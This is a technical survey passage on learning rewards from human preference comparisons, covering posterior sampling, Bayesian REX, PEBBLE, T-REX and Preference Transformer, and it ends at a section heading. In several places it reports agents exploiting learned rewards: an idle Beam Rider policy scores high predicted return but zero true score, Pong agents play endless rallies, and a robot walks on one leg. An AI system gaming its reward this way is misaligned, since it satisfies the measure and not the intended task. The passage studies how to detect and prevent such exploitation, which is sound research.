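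The Laplace approximation can be poor when labels are scarce. Novoseller (2021), in *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that samples from the posterior without assuming its shape. With few labels, the samples from the two methods were visibly different. When the prior ruled out large rewards and the true rewards were near the limit, the Laplace approximation also gave some probability to rewards the prior had excluded.

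### The regret rate

For the version with linear regression, Novoseller and colleagues proved that total regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions and *T* is the number of actions taken.

The proof first shows that the sampled policies converge to the best one. It then fixes the distribution of the first policy in each round and analyzes the second using its information ratio, which is the square of the policy's expected loss in a round divided by the information the round provides about which policy is best. If the ratio is low, the learner must gain a lot of information from any round with a large loss.

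Novoseller and colleagues show that the ratio is eventually at most *SA*/2, half the number of unknown rewards. A policy can choose a different action at each of the *h* steps in an episode, so there are at most *A*^(*Sh*) policies, and identifying the best one takes at most *Sh* log *A* units of information. Over *N* rounds, the second policy's total loss is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{SA}{2}\times Sh\log A\times N} = S\sqrt{\frac{AT\log A}{2}}$$

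with *T* = *Nh*. The last step lets the first policy's distribution change and converge, then adds the losses of both policies.

The usual proof for linear problems would not work here. It relies on the learner gaining information from every run in which it loses reward, but a preference label provides information only about the difference between two runs. In an environment without randomness, two runs of the best policy are identical, so a label comparing them provides no information.

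The result holds with high probability, requires the linear link function, and describes only long-run behavior. For a task with six states, two actions and 50-step episodes, the rate is about 10√*T*. Under the linear link, any two returns differ by at most ½, so even the worst learner loses no more than *T*/100. The proved rate falls below this limit only after about a million actions, or 10,000 comparisons.

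The analysis also widens the reward posterior by a factor that grows slowly with the number of labels. Novoseller and colleagues left this factor out of their experiments because it caused too much exploration, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

The proof's claim that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones also fails when all episodes have the same length, because the variance along (1, …, 1) never shrinks. The policies may still converge, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in such tasks. A harder problem is that the bound on the information ratio assumes the learner picks each policy with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best. Sampling from a widened Gaussian fitted to labels of +½ or −½ only approximates this.

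Novoseller later estimated the information ratio in 680 simulated learning runs on very small tasks with known dynamics. In every run, the ratio stayed well below the number of unknown rewards. This suggests the bound is reasonable, at least for small problems.

### Testing dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. One action earns a small reward that is easy to find. Always choosing the other gives the best chance of reaching a much larger one.
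- The random tasks have 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transitions and rewards. A few of the 50 rewards are much larger than the rest.
- Mountain Car has an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided position and velocity into ten bins each, which gives 100 states, and the car has three actions. Every step costs 1 until the car reaches the top or 500 steps have passed.

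For each task, five simulated judges with different noise settings compared the total rewards of two runs. Four judges were logistic, with temperatures from 0.001 (almost no errors) to 10, or to 100 in Mountain Car. The fifth followed the linear link and made more errors than most of the others. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

They compared the algorithm with two others. The first, every-visit preference Monte Carlo, comes from Wirth and Fürnkranz's *EPMC* (2013). It needs no model of the dynamics, but it explores by taking random actions and assumes that both runs in a comparison start in the same state. The second is an ordinary posterior sampling algorithm that receives the true reward at every step, so its performance serves as an upper limit.

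Dueling posterior sampling clearly outperformed EPMC and came close to the learner that saw the rewards. The researchers tuned EPMC separately for each noise setting but tuned their own algorithm only for the almost error-free judge, so the comparison, if anything, favored EPMC. However, they tuned both using the true rewards, which a real user would not have.

In RiverSwim, most versions did best when the judge made some mistakes. A judge who never errs always prefers a run that collects the small reward over a failed attempt at the large one, so the learner takes longer to give up the small reward.

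The choice of credit assignment model made little difference, although the Gaussian process models were often the best. This is weak evidence about the value of sharing information between states, because the length scale was zero in RiverSwim and the random tasks. This made each reward independent and reduced the preference model to Bayesian logistic regression. The same was true of the preference model in the main Mountain Car results. Only Gaussian process regression in Mountain Car generalised between states, with a length scale of 2 for position and velocity.

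Generalising is also unusually easy in Mountain Car, because every step has the same reward of −1 and smoothing the estimates across states can't introduce an error. The learner only has to discover that shorter runs are better, and it can infer the constant from the labels because the runs differ in length. The random tasks are a better test of credit assignment, because the learner has to find out which of the 50 state-action pairs are valuable.

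None of the tasks is large. Mountain Car has 300 unknown rewards, so the covariance matrix has 90,000 entries. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states, so with three actions the covariance matrix would have about 9 × 10¹⁴ entries. The learner must also run value iteration over all of those states twice per round.

Novoseller's thesis and Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) avoid this by scoring whole trajectories from a few features, which gives no rewards for single steps. Even this can be too slow. One of Novoseller's algorithms learned which gait a person preferred when walking in an exoskeleton, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of gait settings, making it impractical for five or more.

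### A posterior over policies

A learner can avoid a table of rewards by putting the posterior on policies. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, did this in 2012. They assume that the person has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ, and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would have done:

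$$P(\xi_i \succ \xi_j \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta) - d(\xi_i,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance *d*(ξ, θ) is the average difference between trajectory ξ and the trajectories that policy θ would produce from the same starting state. The difference between two trajectories is the sum of their differences in state and action at every step.

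The method samples from the posterior with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient to move towards policies that explain the labels well. Estimating this gradient requires simulating many trajectories for each candidate policy, so the method needs a good simulator.

Wilson and colleagues tested this approach on four standard control tasks, with policies of 12 to 100 parameters. They chose questions either at random or actively, by looking for starting states where two sampled policies behaved differently or by picking the question expected to change the posterior most. With all three selection methods, the approach learned the target policy in every task.

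In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the second active method worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Many of the random questions showed two nearly identical trajectories. Active selection helped much less in the other two tasks, where random questions were already effective. For the robot that had to swing itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. In the bicycle-balancing task, every simulation started close to upright, which made good and bad policies easy to tell apart.

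The answers came from a program that measured distance exactly as the model assumes, but a person might judge it differently. A robot hand that clips the cup and one that misses it by a centimetre follow almost the same path, so the model treats them as nearly equal, but most people would strongly prefer the miss.

Like Contrastive Preference Learning, this approach learns no rewards that can be reused in a new environment. Scaling it up would also take a lot of computation, because a neural network policy can have millions of parameters and every gradient step needs new simulations.

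### A posterior over the last layer of a network

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) fits a posterior over rewards for agents that see only a video game's screen. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), first trains a neural network to summarise each screen *s* as 64 numbers, φ(*s*). The network learns to predict which action led from one screen to the next, what the next screen will be, and how far apart in time two screens are. It also learns to reconstruct the screen from the 64 numbers and to predict the preference labels.

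The method then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 features. The return of a trajectory τ is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} w^\top\varphi(s) = w^\top\Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s\in\tau}\varphi(s)$$

The vector Φ_τ is used in the same way as a visit-count vector, but it has 64 entries no matter how many screens the game can show. The only unknowns are the 64 weights in *w*, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

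MCMC then samples possible weights by repeatedly changing *w* slightly at random and deciding whether to keep the change based on how well the new weights explain the labels. Brown and colleagues compute Φ_τ once for each trajectory, so with 12 trajectories, checking a new set of weights takes only about 768 multiplications. Generating 100,000 samples from 66 labels took about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method for learning rewards from demonstrations has to find the best policy for every candidate reward, which in these games would take more than ten hours per sample on a graphics processor.

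Brown and colleagues handle the unknown scale of the rewards by giving every weight vector a length of 1. An earlier version of the work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), used 65 weights and made their absolute values add up to 1.

"Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences" tests Bayesian REX on five Atari games, with 12 mediocre demonstrations per game and preferences computed from the true scores. It then trains agents on two reward functions from the posterior, the average and the most probable sample. T-REX, an earlier method, fits a single reward network without a posterior.

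| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game. In the racing game Enduro, the average reward led to a score more than three times as high as the most probable reward did. The difference suggests that several quite different rewards fitted the labels, and that picking one of them was risky.

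The posterior can also reveal when a policy exploits an error in the learned reward. In Beam Rider, longer games usually had higher scores, so the learned reward function might give the agent a small reward for staying alive. Brown and colleagues tested this with a policy that did nothing for almost 100,000 steps. The policy's average predicted return was 102.5, far above the 57.6 of the best trained policy they evaluated, but its true score was zero.

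The problem was visible in the spread of the posterior. The 5th percentile of the predicted return was −1,557 for the policy that did nothing, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy. Over so many steps, small uncertainties in the reward per step add up to a large uncertainty in the return.

In Breakout, the same check would have led a cautious user to reject the better policy. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored zero, and its 5th percentile was 1.0. The better policy hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the labels gave no evidence about whether hitting them was good. Its low 5th percentile reflected unfamiliar behaviour rather than poor play.

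Brown and colleagues solved this with more labels. They added one run from each policy, ranked the good policy's run above all the demonstrations and the idle policy's run below them, and ran MCMC again. The 5th percentile changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

Bayesian REX is fast because it freezes the network. If the 64 features leave out something the person cares about, no choice of weights can add it. The posterior can't represent that error because it covers only uncertainty about the weights, not about whether the features are the right ones. Full MCMC over a deep network would cover both, but it is very slow, so many researchers train an ensemble of networks instead.

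Bayesian REX is also not always the best choice for small problems. In grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no real rankings, Bayesian REX had to compare the demonstrations with random behaviour, and the standard Bayesian method did much better. When both methods had only ranked, imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX always did better.

### Later posterior sampling methods

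*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) builds on dueling posterior sampling for a learner that already has old preferences. The learner uses them to form its prior, allowing for the possibility that the rater was not very competent. It then collects new labels purely to explore, without trying to perform well along the way, and outputs the best policy for the most probable rewards and dynamics.

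*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* presents PSPL, an algorithm that adapts top-two Thompson sampling, which looks for a second candidate that differs from the first. This addresses a problem with dueling posterior sampling, where the two policies become the same as the posterior narrows, so comparing them is less informative. The paper also gives the first Bayesian guarantees on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning. Simple regret measures only how far the final policy falls short of the best. PSPL still needs posteriors over both rewards and dynamics, and the paper offers an approximation to make it more practical.

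*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) also extends the theory. It studies choices between two single options, so there are no steps to divide the credit among.

Feng and Fu (2025) return to learning over many steps, with a method that samples action values directly and so needs no model of the dynamics to plan with. Its regret grows as √*T*, multiplied by factors that depend on the horizon and on how complex the set of possible value functions is. The drawback is that the learner has to sample whole value functions from a posterior. If a neural network represents them, this is about as hard as the problem that led Brown and colleagues to freeze all but the last layer.

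## Fitting a neural reward model

Bayesian REX freezes most of its network because sampling every weight would take too long. The more common approach is to train the whole network to find a single reward function that fits the labels, without estimating a posterior.

The network takes a state and an action and outputs a reward. Adding its outputs over a segment gives the segment's return, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two returns into *P*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

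$$L = -\sum_i \left[\mu_i \log P_i + (1-\mu_i)\log(1-P_i)\right]$$

Here μ is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and ½ if they called it a tie. Christiano and colleagues extended this method to deep networks in 2017. *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses this loss, and according to *PrefMoE* (2026), the most common reward model in the field is a network that scores each state-action pair separately.

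### Where the credit comes from

The gradient of the loss shows how one label changes the reward of each step. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s_t^A, a_t^A)} = \mu - P, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s_t^B, a_t^B)} = -(\mu - P)$$

If the network currently gives run A a return of 2 and run B a return of 1, *P* is 0.73. If the person prefers A, training pushes the reward of every step in A up by 0.27 times the learning rate and the reward of every step in B down by the same amount. If the person prefers B, training pushes A's rewards down and B's up by 0.73 times the learning rate. If the person calls it a tie, training pushes A's rewards down and B's up by 0.23 times the learning rate, which brings the two returns closer together.

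Each label pushes the predicted reward of every step in a segment by the same amount, which depends on how far the network's predicted preference was from the label. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish the reach or the pull from the other steps. A label on two 50-step clips pushes the predicted rewards of 50 steps up and 50 down, even if only one step mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that comparing full trajectories makes credit assignment harder than comparing short segments. Some methods, such as the one in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give each step its own weight in the sum, so that some steps get a larger push than others.

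With equal weights, a learner can tell steps apart only because they recur in different combinations. Suppose every reward starts at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the learner has two labels. In the first, run A (wide, grip, jerk) beats run B (straight, grip, slide). In the second, a run with a wide reach, a grip and a slide beats run A. Both predictions start at 50%, so each push is 0.5.

| | Wide | Straight | Grip | Jerk | Slide |
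|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the first label | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Push from the second label | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rewards after one update | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards after two updates | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.23 |

Each label raises and lowers the grip's reward by equal amounts, so it stays at 0. The first label wrongly raises the jerk's reward, but the second lowers it by the same amount, so after one update only the rewards for the two reaches have changed. The network now predicts the first label with 73% confidence but the second still with only 50%. The second label therefore has a larger effect on the next update, which raises the slide's reward above the jerk's.

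This table treats each reward as a separate number. In a network, all the rewards depend on the same weights θ, so pushing one of them moves others. For a small learning rate η and a label in favour of A, the reward of any state-action pair *u* changes by about

$$\Delta r(u) = \eta(1-P)\left[\sum_t k(u, u_t^A) - \sum_t k(u, u_t^B)\right], \qquad k(u,v) = \nabla_\theta r(u)\cdot\nabla_\theta r(v)$$

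where *u*ₜ is the state-action pair at step *t*. The function *k* does the same job as the kernel of a Gaussian process: it sets how far a label about one state-action pair spreads to others. The difference is that nobody chooses a length scale. The spread depends on the network's design and changes during training.

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so without this spread the credit would stay evenly divided among the steps. But the network can also generalise from the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to prefer red boxes because every large box in its training pairs was red.

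### The 2017 experiments

Akrour and colleagues had earlier assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, in control tasks with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues trained on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on the screens of Atari games. The agent practised using the current reward estimates while, at the same time, people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward network trained on their answers.

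The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. People needed some time to understand even very short clips, but for longer clips their judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range. Longer clips each gave the network more information, but less per frame. When the researchers replaced the robotics clips with single steps, the same number of labels gave much worse results.

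With 700 labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were better shaped, because the network gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually precedes high rewards. These rewards are inaccurate as estimates of each step's true reward, but they give the agent earlier feedback on whether its behaviour is likely to lead to high rewards.

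The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a good deal but never matched it. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and these often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. In Q\*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

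The instructions asked people to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. This should encourage people to judge by partial return, as the model assumes. But in the racing game Enduro, people also favoured clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking another. Training on their labels led to better driving than training on the true score, because an agent that starts with random actions rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores.

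The evidence from human labels is more limited than the evidence from synthetic labels. Each human-label result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robotics tasks.

### PEBBLE: relabelling past experience

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. These work well when the reward keeps changing, but they need a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. However, each stored step keeps the reward that the network gave it at the time. If the network only later learns that toppling the cup is bad, the buffer may still hold thousands of steps with high rewards for toppling it.

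*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps stored rewards up to date by recomputing all of them each time the reward network changes. One new label can then change the credit for actions the robot took long ago. On a four-legged walking robot, relabelling alone improved results significantly, and adding an initial period of unsupervised exploration improved them further.

In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, but some took far more labels, with budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 for opening a drawer. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would take 21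 to 35 hours to provide 25,000 labels.

Some behaviours needed very few labels. Lee and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 labels they gave themselves, compared with 900 in a 2017 study, although the two studies had no common standard for judging the flip. With 200 labels, they also corrected a two-legged robot that had achieved a top score under a hand-written reward by walking on one leg.

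PEBBLE became the base for much of the later work, and *PRIMT* (2025) uses it for every method it compares. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reviews several successors, each of which changes one part:

- RUNE rewards the agent for reaching states where several reward networks disagree.
- QPA asks about behaviour that resembles what the current policy does, so that labels are relevant to the policy's next update.
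- RIME filters out labels that look like mistakes.
- Multi-Type Preference Learning trains the network to give similar returns to segments that the person called equal.

The strongest challenge comes from Kharyal and colleagues, who tested a method that learns from ratings of single segments against PEBBLE and two of its successors, QPA and SURF, on six simulated locomotion tasks. The rating method learned significantly faster than all three in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Each method had the same number of labels, so the preference methods required the judge to watch twice as many segments. However, a program supplied all the labels, and it could easily place each return in the right band. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms on people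 other than themselves.

### T-REX: cutting up ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts with a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best and collects no labels during training. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network that takes a game's screen as input. T-REX therefore cuts random snippets from each pair and assumes that the one from the higher-ranked demonstration is better. For most Atari games, it trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long.

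Many of these labels are wrong. If T-REX cut only the pulls from the two drawer runs, it would label the jerk in run A as better than the smooth slide in run B. Such errors should average out if a better demonstration is usually better throughout. That was probably true in these tests, because the demonstrations came from successive stages of an agent's training. It would be less true of demonstrations from people who are good at different parts of a task.

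T-REX also requires the snippet from the better demonstration to start at least as late as the snippet from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the beginning of a good one, and it encourages the network to give higher rewards as the game progresses. The learned reward therefore mixes what is good in itself with signs of progress.

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs per game, so a typical run would have done worse.

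T-REX tolerated ranking errors in about 15% of pairs on a simulated hopping robot. When workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked the Atari demonstrations, their labels were only 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Bayesian REX later extended this approach to infer a posterior over reward functions.

### Keeping the rewards in range

The two labels in the drawer example do not contradict each other, so the network can always reduce the loss by making the differences between rewards larger. A penalty on large weights limits this growth. Christiano and colleagues adjusted theirs to keep the loss on labels held back from training between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For Atari, they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

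"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from *P* to 0.9*P* + 0.05. Suppose a person picks the segment whose predicted return is lower by 6. The gradient on each step's predicted reward has a magnitude of almost 1 under the plain loss, but only 0.04 under the adjusted loss. The answer is probably a mistake under this assumption, so it barely changes the credit each step receives.

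PEBBLE limits each reward to between −1 and 1 by applying a tanh function to the network's output. This keeps training stable, but no step can then be more than 2 points worse than another. If toppling the cup were 5 points worse than avoiding it, the network could fit the labels only by spreading the rest of the penalty over other steps.

Limiting rewards after training can do more damage. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) clips extreme rewards and then applies tanh, which preserves the order of single-step rewards but not always the order of returns. A segment with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher return than one with rewards of 1 and 1, but after tanh their returns are about 1.0 and 1.5. T-REX's Atari agents had a related problem, because a sigmoid made every reward positive and the agents therefore always received some reward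 for staying alive.

Because the reward's constant offset and scale are arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues normalized the network's outputs to have zero mean and a fixed standard deviation. This alone would be unsafe in tasks where the agent can end an episode early. They had already removed such endings from the agent's experience, replacing most of them with penalties the agent had to learn, because the endings would have revealed information about the task.

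### Retraining as the policy changes

A reward network is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared, and the policy moves away from that behaviour as it improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. These agents played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

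The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected at a decreasing rate as training went on. For Atari, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour carried enough weight. In the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE collected a batch of labels every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes.

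### Ensembles in place of a posterior

A single network does not show how uncertain its rewards are. The usual substitute for a posterior is an ensemble of several networks trained on the same labels from different random initial weights. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised rewards. PEBBLE also uses three, and T-REX uses five for its robotics tasks.

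The spread between networks reflects what the labels do not determine. In a simple table of rewards, if the only labels compare run A with run B, training changes only the combination of rewards that those labels depend on. Everything else stays at its random starting value, so the starting values act as a rough prior. In a network, training also changes other rewards through generalisation, and networks with the same design may all generalise in the same wrong way. The spread is then small despite the error. Three networks are also too few to estimate the spread well. Even if they were perfect draws from the posterior, a standard deviation estimated from three draws is typically off by almost half.

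The researcher also has to remove the arbitrary constants before comparing the networks' rewards. One network might give the slide and the jerk rewards of 2 and 1, while another gives them 12 and 11. Both predict the same preferences, but their rewards for each movement differ by 10, which looks like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) prevents this by penalising each network for rewards far from zero, a step it says researchers often overlook.

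The spread can guide the agent as well as help choose which pairs to label. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) models each step's reward as a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. It includes this uncertainty in the predicted preferences and gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. It also tests each network on the newest labels before retraining, as part of a scheme for resetting members of the ensemble.

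### How this compares with the Bayesian approach

Neural reward models seem to need far more data than the mini-golf model. The methods in this section used 50 to 50,000 comparisons, while the mini-golf study used 15 per person. The mini-golf model had far fewer unknowns, which probably explains much of the difference. With the same Atari demonstrations, neither T-REX nor Bayesian REX consistently outperformed the other.

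*RewardUQ* provides the clearest comparison of uncertainty estimates, using reward models for language models. It tested three kinds of ensemble-style method against a Bayesian model of the network's last layer, which uses the Laplace approximation. The Bayesian model did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. For both of these methods, starting from a model already trained to predict preferences mattered more than the choice between them. These reward models give one score to a whole answer, so the results do not show which method better estimates the uncertainty of a single step. The study also did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies.

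Bayesian REX combines the two approaches. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise treats the last layer's weights as uncertain and uses a deep network to supply the features.

The clearest advantage of neural models is scale. PEBBLE's small reward network has about 131,000 weights between its hidden layers. A full covariance matrix for those weights would have 17 billion entries, compared with 90,000 for the rewards in Mountain Car. An ensemble of three networks needs only three sets of weights. However, *VaDar* (2026) points out that assigning consistent rewards for progress across a very long task with many stages is hard, and that an agent may exploit errors in a learned reward instead of finishing the task.

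## Learning which steps mattered

In a standard neural reward model, one label pushes the reward of every step in a segment by the same amount. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that people don't weigh every step equally, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how a few decisive moments shape people's judgement of an experience. If someone chose between two segments because the cup fell in one of them, the label should mostly change the reward of the reach that hit the cup.

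Pushing the rewards of all steps in a segment equally can leave them too flat. In a simulated task where a robot arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard model gave most steps about 0.4 to 0.5. The paper's explanation is that the loss stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher total, though the push actually fades rather than stops. When the network predicts a label with 99% confidence, the push is only 0.01, even if the network has credited the wrong steps. As *PAWS* (2026) points out, training checks the rewards only as totals over whole segments, while the policy later uses them one step at a time.

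Several methods therefore estimate how much each step counts. They differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Weights learned from the labels alone

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the usual reward network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The reward for a step can now depend on everything earlier in the segment, and the judge is assumed to give the steps unequal weights:

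$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^B\, r_t^B - \sum_t w_t^A\, r_t^A\right)}$$

The network first summarises each step, together with all the steps before it, as a list of numbers. The preference attention layer then computes a reward *r*ₜ, a query *q*ₜ and a key *k*ₜ from each summary. The reward is a single number, and the query and key are lists. Multiplying the query of step *i* by the key of step *t* gives a score for how much attention step *i* pays to step *t*. A softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the weight of step *t* is the average attention it receives from all *H* steps:

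$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

Later steps can affect a step's weight but not its reward. For example, a careless reach can get a larger weight because the cup falls a moment later.

The weights change how far each label moves each reward. Differentiating the loss gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t^A} = w_t^A\,(\mu - P)$$

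which is the standard model's push, μ − *P*, multiplied by the step's weight. Suppose the weights in run A are 0.6 for the reach, 0.1 for the grip and 0.3 for the pull, and the network predicts 50-50. A label in favour of A then pushes the three rewards up by 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15 times the learning rate. With equal weights, each push would be 0.17.

Training also shifts the attention weights towards steps with above-average rewards in the winning run and below-average rewards in the losing run. This can strengthen a correct guess about which step mattered, but it can also reinforce a wrong one.

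The method learns only from the labels, which don't separate a step's weight from its reward because the prediction depends only on their product. This matters because Kim and colleagues discard the weights after training and give the agent only the rewards. Suppose knocking over the cup has a reward of −1 and a weight of 0.8, while a smooth pull has a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.2. The products are −0.8 and +0.4, so the fallen cup affects the predicted preference more than the smooth pull does. But the agent receives the unweighted rewards, −1 and +2, which make the smooth pull count more. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

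The researchers tested the method on fixed datasets of robot behaviour and labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves. The table shows averages over eight training runs. The robot-arm figures are success rates, and the others are scores on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The LSTM is an older type of network that remembers earlier steps but weights them equally.

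| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer's advantage in hopping and walking may have little to do with step weights. When Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) retrained both models on the same labels in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the standard model averaged 77.7 on these tasks and Preference Transformer averaged 80.6. They had prevented negative rewards in both models because they suspected that negative rewards were teaching the robots to end episodes early. The original 21-point gap may therefore have come largely from details such as the constant that the labels do not determine.

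Kim and colleagues also trained on synthetic labels, computed by adding up the true rewards with equal weights. In hopping and walking, the standard model scored 79.6 with these labels, about the same as Preference Transformer's 80.1. The results with human labels differed partly because people marked down robots that had flipped over or were about to fall, which the true reward ignored. In the maze, however, Preference Transformer still led by 50.0 to 26.3, even though the synthetic labels gave every step equal weight. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history produces rewards that are easier to learn from. A high score therefore does not show that the model's weights identify the steps that mattered to the judge.

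The direct evidence about the weights consists of examples. In plots of two maze segments, the weight spiked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The comparison with the LSTM does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the two networks differ in other ways.

### The cost of history-dependent rewards

Some behaviour can't be rewarded properly without a record of earlier steps. Kim and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip with 300 labels, while an agent with an ordinary reward model failed to learn it. To reward the second rotation, the model needs input showing that the first has happened.

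But standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. Suppose a smooth pull normally earns 2 but earns 0 after the cup has fallen, and the robot's state does not record whether the cup has fallen. The same action in the same state then earns different rewards in different runs, and the robot can only learn their average.

Adding the history to the state is the obvious remedy, but it makes the problem much larger. With 500 state-action pairs, the last three steps alone can form up to 125 million combinations. Adding the history also weakens the guarantee that Jia and colleagues proved for fixed datasets, because that guarantee is strongest when many histories lead to the same state.

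Kim and colleagues mostly trained policies that saw only the current state, even though the predicted reward could depend on up to 100 earlier steps. When they added the previous step's predicted reward to the state, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze tasks and from 83.7 to 76.9 in the hopping and walking tasks. They blame the learning algorithm, whose settings had been chosen for ordinary rewards. A single number is also a poor summary of so many steps, so the test is weak evidence of how a policy with the full history would do.

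### Attention from a model that predicts states

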